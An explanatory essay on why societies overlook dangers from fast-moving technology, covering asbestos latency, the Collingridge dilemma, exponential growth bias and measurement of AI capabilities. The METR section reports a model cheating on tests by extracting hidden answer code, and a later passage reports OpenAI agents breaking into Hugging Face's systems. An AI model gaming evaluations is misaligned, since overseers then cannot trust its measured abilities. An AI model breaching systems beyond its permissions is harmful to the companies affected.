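# Why societies overlook the dangers of fast-moving technology, and how the argument applies to AI

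## The claim that societies overlook technological danger

The argument is that societies adopt new technology faster than they learn of its dangers, and that commercial interest and competition between firms widen the gap. Philosophers, scientists and environmental officials have made versions of this argument since at least the mid-twentieth century, about asbestos, television, pesticides and machines that learn. It now comes up regularly in disputes over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI).

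A hazard is something that can cause harm, and its risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An early warning is evidence or a reasoned argument that a technology may do harm, available before anyone has established that it does.

Nobody disputes the mild version of the claim, that societies sometimes react late. The strong version is that the power to build things grows faster than the power to foresee their effects, that warnings tend to exist well before the damage is irreversible, and that the people who could act on them usually don't. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then director of the European Environment Agency, wrote in his preface to the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) that the innovative powers of science seemed to be outstripping its ability to predict the consequences. According to the University of Reading, David Gee, who initiated that study, thinks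 *Homo stupidus* would be a better name for the species than *Homo sapiens* because people learn so badly from past cases, though the same account allows that they have sometimes heeded a warning in time. The claim that people usually fail to act on warnings needs evidence, and it is by far the hardest part to support.

### Winner's sleepwalkers

The best-known philosophical version of this claim comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who asked why a culture built on machines had thought so little about them. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) blames much of this neglect on faith in progress. But he also describes "technological somnambulism", in which people "willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of the conditions of their lives. He gives three reasons for thinking that they do.

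One reason societies overlook the danger is that people see a technology as a mere tool, which they pick up, use and put down. Once the telephone call ends or the plane lands, its effects seem to be over. On this view a device is morally neutral, because the same knife can slice a loaf or stab a passer-by, and the only question is who is holding it.

Another reason is that makers are separate from users. Engineers and repairmen deal with how things work, while everyone else cares only about what those things do for them. In his experience, though, engineers do not look beyond the workings. When he asked engineering friends for the founding principles of their discipline, the question puzzled them.

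Meanwhile the technology rebuilds daily life, and hardly anyone notices. Television is his most telling example. None of the people who perfected it, and few of those who bought a set, meant it to mind the children. A forecast in the 1930s that people would one day watch for seven hours a day would have drawn laughter, and by the time he wrote, surveys found Americans doing about that. People had judged the device on narrow grounds: whether it met a need, worked better than the last one, made a profit or offered a convenience. He compares this to signing a contract and learning the terms afterwards. (A related predicament, in which a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known, goes by the name of the Collingridge dilemma.)

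Winner rejects technological determinism, the idea that inventions drive social change and people can only watch, because it doesn't adequately account for the real choices that arise as technology and society change.

But his essay is weaker evidence about danger than its reputation suggests. He chose the examples himself as illustrations, and his subject is unexamined change, much of which hurts nobody. In his preface, he complains that efficiency and risk are almost the only questions about technology that get a thorough hearing, so citing him for the view that nobody worries about hazards nearly reverses his position. He does offer a reason why the questions people ask about a new device may be too narrow to reveal its effects.

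### Wiener's two clocks

A generation earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had a different worry. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His example was checkers programs that recorded past games and adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of the board according to what had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

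Wiener argues that even if people can, in principle, understand everything such a machine does, understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task. Their criticism then comes too late to matter. A driver whose senses respond too slowly hits the wall before he brakes. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximize output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch does not help him much unless he also has the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work normally but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his legs are.

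He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, and that understanding of machines has to grow in step with their performance. He saw a mismatch of speed in science as a whole too, but there the process is slower than the people in it. Fifty years of science count for as much as a day in one person's life, and a single scientist sees only a small part of where the work is heading. He thought this was no excuse for assuming that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

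This differs from sleepwalking because the driver in the example is awake and still hits the wall, so more public attention would not prevent the crash. However, the argument is conditional, and its evidence in 1960 was limited to checkers programs, a hypothetical factory and some fairy tales. It depends on the machine's speed relative to its operators', and it loses its force wherever they can slow the machine down, cap its output in advance, or test it where mistakes do little harm. Whether they can do so is a factual question whose answer will vary from one technology to the next.

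### From a sign of danger to action

Responding to a hazard takes five steps. Somebody has to produce a sign of danger, by measuring, testing or noticing. Somebody has to understand it. It then has to reach the people who can do something, and they have to believe it and act. Engineers who study accidents think along similar lines. Paté-Cornell, for example, holds in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that signals are useful if an organisation can interpret them, has channels that carry them accurately, and can filter them and react to the true ones.

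A carbon monoxide leak from the boiler in a rented flat can go unrepaired for five reasons. The flat may have no detector. If it has one, the tenant may mistake the alarm for a low-battery warning. If the tenant understands the alarm and tells the letting agent, the agent may forget to tell the landlord. The landlord may get the message but think the tenant is overreacting, or he may believe it and still leave the repair until spring because plumbers are expensive in January. These failures need largely different remedies. Installing a detector, for example, wouldn't help if the landlord already knows about the leak and is putting off the repair.

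Societies failed at all these points in the historical cases too. According to *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that summarises the European Environment Agency's 2001 study, nobody collated the data on benzene's harm to workers, so the signs hardly existed in usable form. British officials identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in cattle in 1986 but did not start research into whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. Meanwhile, the government offered the absence of evidence as reassurance, though nobody was looking for any, and it turned out that cows did pass the disease on. For short-term economic and political reasons, decision-makers ignored even warnings that were both loud and late about asbestos, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, the pollution of the Great Lakes and acid rain.

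The same chapter has two useful terms for the earlier links. "Institutional ignorance" means that somebody in society has the relevant information but the people deciding do not, which better communication can fix. "Societal ignorance" means that nobody has the information. Addressing it requires research, and technologies that people can still change when something unexpected happens.

Awareness, knowledge and concern are also easy to confuse. People are aware of a danger if they have heard of it, knowledgeable if they can say what it consists of, and concerned if they worry about it. Most people have heard that carbon monoxide kills, but some of them don't know that it has no smell. A smoker can list the diseases that tobacco causes and still smoke without worrying. A town can worry about a factory for years while nobody does anything about it. Jiménez Beltrán thought that something like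 this concern without action explained much of the record. He wrote in the preface to the 2001 volume that the lack of political will seemed even more important than the lack of trusted information.

Societies don't have to take these steps in order. Maynard points out in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, that the EU banned steroid growth promoters in livestock because the public was concerned, against the advice of its own scientific committee and the World Health Organization. Concern led to action there without expert agreement on the danger. By 2026, pollsters had found that most Americans were worried about AI, but those findings measure only concern. A society that is worried about a danger isn't overlooking it in the ordinary sense of the word, though it may still be doing nothing about it.

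### The *Late Lessons* cases

The main collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's two volumes. The first covers 14 hazards, including X-rays, overfishing, asbestos and BSE. Its editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what costs and benefits resulted, and what lessons follow. In many of the cases, action came years or decades after the warning, and in some, more than a century after. Most of the contributors, who were technical experts and not economists, could not answer the question about costs and benefits.

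The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke and DDT. It also adds newer subjects, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, on which the science was still unsettled. The agency chose the topics on advice from the editor, an editorial team and advisory board, members of its Scientific Committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. It approached only authors who had already studied their case extensively, gave them a common set of questions, and sent the chapters to outside reviewers.

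That makes the chapters well informed, but it also means that people deeply involved in a hazard wrote its history. Joe Farman, for example, helped discover the ozone hole and wrote the ozone chapter. The publisher also wanted to encourage earlier action. This doesn't make the facts wrong, but it affects which facts the book includes.

### Two faults in arguing from disasters

The cases were chosen for the collection because they went wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, states that in every case in the first volume, warnings existed and no preventive action followed. The editors had noticed the imbalance and invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but judged none suitable. Listing everything that can happen after a warning helps show how this selection affects the argument.

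| | Regulators acted in time | Regulators did not |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Harm averted, and often nothing left to write about | The cases of 2001 |
| **The danger was not real** | A false alarm | Nothing happened, and people forgot |

The strong claim is that societies neglect most of the warnings that turn out to be right. Testing it requires knowing how many correct warnings were heeded as well as how many were neglected, and the first volume covers only the neglected ones. Its fourteen cases are consistent with a society that neglects fourteen of every fifteen correct warnings, but also with one that neglects fourteen out of fourteen hundred. Heeded warnings are hard to count because a disaster that somebody prevented leaves few traces. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* makes a related point: when one set of benefits and harms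 comes about, others that might have happened to other people do not. Maynard complains that the 2001 volume plainly takes the view that regulators often get things wrong, when there is "no way of knowing" how often they get them right.

His objection also weakens the optimists' case, since they cannot count the successes either. A collection of failures can't show how common a kind of breakdown is, but it can still show that the breakdown happens and how, step by step.

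The other fault is hindsight. In his 2001 preface Jiménez Beltrán writes that the asbestos cancers took people by surprise and, a paragraph later, that the first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Both can be right, since the earliest warnings concerned dust scarring the lungs and the cancers came to light afterwards. But a modern reader picks out the 1898 report because of the deaths that followed, which an official reading it in 1898 could not have known about. The question put to the contributors makes this worse, because anyone who starts from a known harm and searches backward for the first credible warning will probably find something. A similar search on a substance that proved harmless might well turn up an equally worrying paper, but hardly anybody has reason to make it.

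Some of the harms were real surprises. Until 1974, when scientists first proposed a way for chlorofluorocarbons (the gases in refrigerators and spray cans) to damage the ozone layer, nobody making decisions about these gases had considered the possibility. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* acknowledges in its conclusions that some costly consequences "could not have been" foreseen.

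Hindsight cannot explain every case, however. In the 1960s the Swann Committee, a group of British experts, anticipated many of the later problems with feeding antibiotics to livestock, but officials did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. The committee recorded its warning at the time, so later knowledge cannot have sharpened it. Such records are much stronger evidence than a historian's judgement that the signs were there.

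### What would count against the claim

The best test would be to list warnings before their outcomes are known, then follow them long enough to see which prove right. If regulators acted in time on most of the correct warnings, the strong claim would be false, even if one could name many disasters. Many false alarms that led to costly precautions would also weaken the claim, since they would suggest that society overreacts to possible dangers. Hansen and Tickner looked for such false alarms and, using a strict definition, accepted few.

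The claim would also be weaker if the people who delayed had known the danger and judged the benefits worth the risk. Maynard gives the example of organophosphate insecticides, which damage the nervous system at high doses but also protect crops and public health. Someone who keeps using them after weighing the harms and benefits hasn't overlooked the danger, though he may have judged badly or weighed other people's lives against his own profits. If nobody could have known about a danger, it is a mistake to blame inattention, because the problem was how little anyone can foresee.

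The part about commerce needs its own test. If the delays were just as long for hazards from which no company profited, and in industries without rivals, then money and competition would explain little. Some of these tests can be run on AI while events are still unfolding, because companies and governments are now writing down warnings before anyone knows whether they will prove right. If a developer holds back a profitable product because of a test result, before the product has hurt anyone, that is evidence against the claim, though only weak evidence if the developer releases the product a month later because a rival has released one.

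## Harm that appears late and is hard to measure

Someone needs evidence of a danger before anyone can pass on or ignore a warning about it. With a new technology, that evidence may not exist yet, even if everyone involved is honest and paying attention. Some harms take decades to appear, and some products change faster than researchers can test them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Parson summarises it in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), while a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to regulate it well, partly because engineers are still changing it and partly because many effects depend on how people use it. The effects eventually become clear with experience, but by then people have arranged their lives and businesses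 around the technology and resist changing it. A commuter who bought a house twenty miles from work because he had a car can't easily give up the car when he learns about smog.

The benefits also tend to come quickly and go to people who notice them, while the harms come later and are spread thinly. Scientists usually disagree at first about a new kind of harm, and people who would lose money from regulation join the argument. Officials may also need new legal powers. The law offers little protection in the meantime. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a successful lawsuit for damages typically requires evidence of harm, and that legislatures often wait for headlines and organised campaigns before they act.

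Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest, because a new technology can do harm in familiar ways. Chemists already understand what comes out of a new engine's exhaust, for instance. He even counts nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest example of the dilemma, among the successes. There were few plants to control, engineers built several layers of safeguards into them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to kill 4,000 eventually, while coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Parson concedes that a few decades with a low death toll can't show that a rare catastrophe is under control.

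He finds the dilemma much harder to escape when a substance does harm in a way nobody knew was possible, as with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, or when the harm depends on how people respond to a product, as with smartphones. He also finds it hard to escape for technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing, including AI.

For these cases, Parson proposes that officials take more speculative risks seriously, asking how people might want to use a new capability and stating openly how uncertain the answers are. They would sometimes have to impose controls, including limits on research, before they knew exactly which ones were needed. They would then tighten or loosen the rules as evidence came in, and expert bodies would get more authority to do so. Parson admits that some controls would prove excessive, that firms would need a way to challenge them, and that power would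 move from elected bodies towards experts. His scheme depends on somebody continuing to collect evidence after the rules are in place, because otherwise officials have no grounds for changing them.

### The arithmetic of latency

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm. It hides the most harm when use is growing quickly. Suppose that the number of people who have ever used a product doubles every year and that the harm takes five years to appear. Five years ago, the number was 1/32 of what it is today, so only 1 in 32 of the people who have used the product started long enough ago to show any harm. If the number doubles every *d* years and the latency is *L* years, this fraction is 2^(−*L*/*d*). With the same five-year latency but a doubling time of ten years, it would be about 71 per cent.

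Suppose 32 million people have used the product and it eventually makes 1 in 1,000 of them ill. Only the one million who started at least five years ago have had time to fall ill, and about 1,000 of them have. Dividing those 1,000 cases by all 32 million users gives a risk of 1 in 32,000, which is 32 times too low. If a single use is enough to cause the illness, about 31,000 more people would fall ill even if the product were banned that day.

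If none of *n* people has come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. This "rule of three" holds because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n* (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). A company with 3,200 users, all healthy, can therefore rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 for harm that appears immediately. But if its user numbers have doubled every year, only 100 of those people started five or more years ago, so for harm that takes five years to appear, the company can rule out only rates above about 3 per cent.

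The rule works only if doctors would recognise a case when they saw one. When an illness is already common for other reasons, a few extra cases don't stand out, and researchers need a comparison group to detect them.

### Asbestos from 1898 to 1999

Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed over 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, begins its record of harm in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an easily demonstrated danger to health. She also reported that a medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found its particles jagged, like glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their reports circulated widely among policymakers, who neither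 refuted them nor acted on them.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man told him that the nine other people in his workroom had all died at around thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that, from what he heard, employers now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Nobody checked whether the nine had died. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, but that report had little effect either.

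How much officials could have known at this point is disputed. The historian Peter Bartrip argues in *Too little, too late* that there was no compelling medical or scientific evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s, and that the scattered early references look like knowledge only in hindsight. He is probably right that the evidence was thin, but that was partly because nobody followed it up. Tracing nine workers from one factory would have required no new science. Insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough by 1918 to refuse to cover asbestos workers.

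Newman Taylor's *The Asbestos Story* dates public awareness of the danger to 1924, when Nellie Kershaw died aged 33, having spent seven years spinning asbestos fibre into yarn. After more cases, government inspectors carried out a proper investigation in 1928 and 1929, published as the Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*. Gee and Greenberg recount that among the 363 workers studied, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) affected none of those who had worked for less than four years and 66 per cent of those who had worked for 20 years or more. A survey of new recruits would therefore have found no asbestosis. Even the report's figures were probably too low, because the inspectors examined only people still at work and missed those who had left because they were ill.

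When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers reassured themselves by pointing to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. Deane had warned against this mistake in 1898, noting that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

The 1929 findings led to the world's first asbestos dust regulations, in 1931. The regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and there were just two prosecutions under them before 1969. Meanwhile, two types of cancer that take much longer to appear were developing.

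| Disease | Exposure typically needed | Time from first exposure to disease | When the link became firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Usually 10 years or more | Rare in the first years, common after 20 | 1930 |
| Lung cancer | Usually 10 years or more | 20 to 25 years | 1955 |
| Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen | Sometimes only months | About 40 years on average | 1960 to 1964 |

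In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers at a Rochdale factory with 20 or more years of exposure to asbestos had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The obvious reply was that these people had breathed the heavier dust common before the 1931 rules. Few workers had yet spent 20 years in the cleaner conditions, so nobody could test this explanation, and by the time enough of them had, dust levels had fallen again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It allowed each generation of managers to say, often correctly, that conditions had improved, and to conclude that the danger had passed, although nobody had shown this. In 1964 researchers suggested that the factory's special hazards to life might have been "completely eliminated".

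Doctors in South Africa traced 47 cases of mesothelioma and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. For some patients, the only contact had been playing on waste dumps as children. In a London study of 76 cases, over half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease.

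But Britain didn't ban all asbestos for another 35 years. When the government issued new rules in 1969, it still didn't take cancer into account. It tightened the rules in the 1980s after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months in a Yorkshire factory. It adopted a full ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999. Asbestos protected against fire, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. But by the 1970s, manufacturers had substitutes for most uses.

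By the mid-1990s asbestos cancers were killing an estimated 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was rising. Forecasters in 1999 expected some 250,000 cases of mesothelioma in the European Union over the following 35 years. According to a Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The long delay between exposure and cancer explains why the cancers came as a surprise and why each round of evidence was out of date, but not why the inspectors hardly enforced the 1931 rules or why the ban took so long once most experts agreed.

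### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can try to measure what an AI model makes possible before anyone is harmed, but the models keep changing. One major worry is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models didn't have the usual safety filters, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

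Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

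There were some signs that the models helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells, against 55 per cent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into virologists, but not that they gave no help. The researchers also warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

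Newer models had also come out by the time the paper appeared. Participants did most of their work with older systems, since they got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper is dated 18 February 2026. Two days later METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, added GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models on the chart could complete had been doubling every four months. At that rate it would have grown nearly threefold in the six months between the end of the trial and the date on the paper. Those are mostly software tasks, and skill at them may not carry over to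 pipetting, but a reassuring result about old models becomes weaker evidence about new ones as models improve.

This is the latency lacuna again, with a delay of months instead of decades. Whenever researchers finish studying a model, someone can object that people now use a different one. If the result is worrying, someone can also say that the developer has fixed the problem. Both objections may be correct, but nobody can know without another study, which will also take months.

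### When the measuring tasks run out

METR's chart is supposed to keep up with these changes. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task took the humans. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon may take far less than two hours to do the work.

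To find the crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon must lie beyond them, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there is hardly any data. METR anticipated this problem and in January 2026 increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

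Cheating also made models' abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had examined with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and whether it counted those attempts as failures.

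Longer tasks take longer to prepare, and testers may have little time with a new model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks for a preliminary assessment published in September. Newsroom America reports that METR's updated chart, released on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but remained weaker where the work called for judgement. METR's staff found no evaluation designed by an AI model useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the accompanying post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and, later in the title, called those capabilities "harder to measure".

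There is a separate argument that such tests make AI look more capable than it is. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives him some support. By the company's own estimate, its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. That is well short of a 16-hour horizon. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program score it. Yet success on OpenAI's tasks still doubled in seven months, so Naam's objection applies more strongly to the level than to the direction. (How well people judge growth of this kind is a separate problem.)

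Access to a company's internal data doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a central estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times during the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

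### Which harms of AI would show late

Many harms from AI would be visible almost immediately. If an AI agent deletes a company's records or breaks into a computer network, there is a victim, a date and usually a log of what happened. People can respond quickly to harm like this. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that the growth sped up after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

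Loss of skill would be much harder to see. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI assistant may do excellent work for years while getting worse at reading them alone. Her hospital would find out only when the assistant failed or made a mistake that she no longer knew how to catch. The effect on beginners could take longer still to appear, because a trainee who never learned to read scans unaided might not be responsible for checking other people's work until ten years later. If the number of such trainees were doubling every year, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have that responsibility yet.

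An increased risk of a rare catastrophe could also leave no trace for a long time. If AI raised the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic from almost nothing to 2 per cent, there would most likely still be no epidemic in the first ten years. Ten years without an epidemic would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as roughly 26 per cent. The rule of three, which approximates this limit as 3/*n*, gives a slightly higher figure of 30 per cent because the number of years is so small.

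Comparison groups are also getting harder to find. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices and network that their internet-only group used, but 4 of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study. Nobody blocks AI outside a laboratory, so a hospital that wants to know in 2036 whether its radiologists have lost skill would need to test them without AI now and record who starts using it and when. Gee and Greenberg observe that this kind of long-term monitoring rarely meets anyone's short-term needs.

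## How people judge fast change

People can misjudge how fast a technology is changing even when they have good measurements. Psychologists and sociologists have described several ways people misread evidence. Most would make a society too relaxed about a new danger, but at least one could make it too anxious.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of participants gave less than half that figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

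Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge a quantity that keeps doubling as if it rose by equal steps. Most people's mistake is slightly more complex. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, participants in the earlier experiments multiplied, but by too little. If the true growth factor is e^*b*, their answers fitted a factor of *α*e^(*βb*), with *α* equal to 1 or a little more and *β*, the fraction of the true exponent they used, typically below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so someone with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and would predict about 400.

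Seeing more of the series didn't help, as the title of the 1978 paper states. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that inverting the numbers, so that people saw a falling series instead of a rising one, reduced the error considerably. A hospital could use this by reporting the time between new patients, such as 40 minutes, then 20, then 10, instead of the number of patients per day.

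The coronavirus pandemic let researchers study the bias with real numbers that people cared about. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of cases in the country on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. They remembered something close to a straight line, with figures that were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which suggests that poor arithmetic wasn't the only cause. President Trump had been playing down the virus, and his supporters may have believed him.

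Two further experiments tested whether correcting people would change their views. In one, half of the participants were first told, in three sentences, that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that American cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their guesses, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. But they may have done so because the doubling time alarmed them, rather than because their mistake had been corrected.

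The other experiment avoids this problem. Everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time, and had to predict the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, for dates three days apart. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of the people who predicted the final number directly, and they were more in favour of distancing and a lockdown. Better arithmetic therefore changed opinions, at least during the survey. The effects on opinion were statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), and the researchers measured what people supported, not whether they stayed at home.

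### The same growth in different words

People's estimates also depend heavily on how the growth is described. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes an experiment conducted in the same month of the pandemic with 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. The researchers excluded students of mathematics and science. Participants read that a country had 974 cases of a disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. One group was told that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and the other that they were doubling every three days. Both descriptions give the same growth rate, which leads to about a million cases.

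The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Adding 26 per cent of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the typical student in the first group came close to assuming the same increase each day. The typical answer in the second group was still too low by a factor of four, but doubling 974 eight times instead of ten gives about the same number.

At the end, the researchers showed the students the question again and asked how most other participants had answered. In the growth-rate group, 83 per cent thought the others had guessed too low, as did 91 per cent in the doubling-time group. They were right about the others, but 90 per cent of the growth-rate group and 67 per cent of the doubling-time group had guessed too low themselves, so knowing about the bias evidently does not remove it. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential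 Growth*, found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy even though they were paid according to their performance.

The students were even worse at estimating the benefit of slowing the disease. Cutting its growth to 9 per cent a day, or equivalently lengthening its doubling time to eight days, would prevent about 985,000 cases in the 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 when the slowdown was described as a growth rate and 82,000 when it was described as a doubling time. This matters for any policy meant to slow something that is growing, because people see its drawbacks at once but miss most of its benefit.

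A fairly simple remedy is to describe growth in terms of time instead of the number of cases. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), the same researchers asked other students how long it would take to reach a million cases, and the median answer, 30 days, was correct. When students who had the doubling times were asked how much time the measures would gain, their median answer, 50 days, was also correct. About a third of them still guessed too low, compared with 87 per cent of those asked about the number of cases.

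Graphs can help as well, though less reliably. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, steady doubling appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated the most when the graph had an ordinary scale with room for a much bigger epidemic, which made the early growth look flat. With a logarithmic scale they were close to correct at the slowest growth rate, 31 per cent a day, but not at the faster ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, and that many misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis.

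### Equal steps and doubling in AI

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI model goes from one hour to two in four months. Someone who expects equal steps will add an hour every four months, while someone who expects exponential growth will double the horizon each time.

| Time after the two-hour reading | Equal steps | Continued doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 8 hours |
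| 1 year | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 years | 8 hours | 128 hours |

After four months the two forecasts differ by only an hour, which the uncertainty in such measurements could easily hide. After two years, one person expects a model that can do a day's work, and the other expects one that can do more than three weeks' work. The first person expects the horizon to reach 16 hours in nearly five years, and the second expects it in one. A planner would probably find the disagreement easier to understand as a difference in dates.

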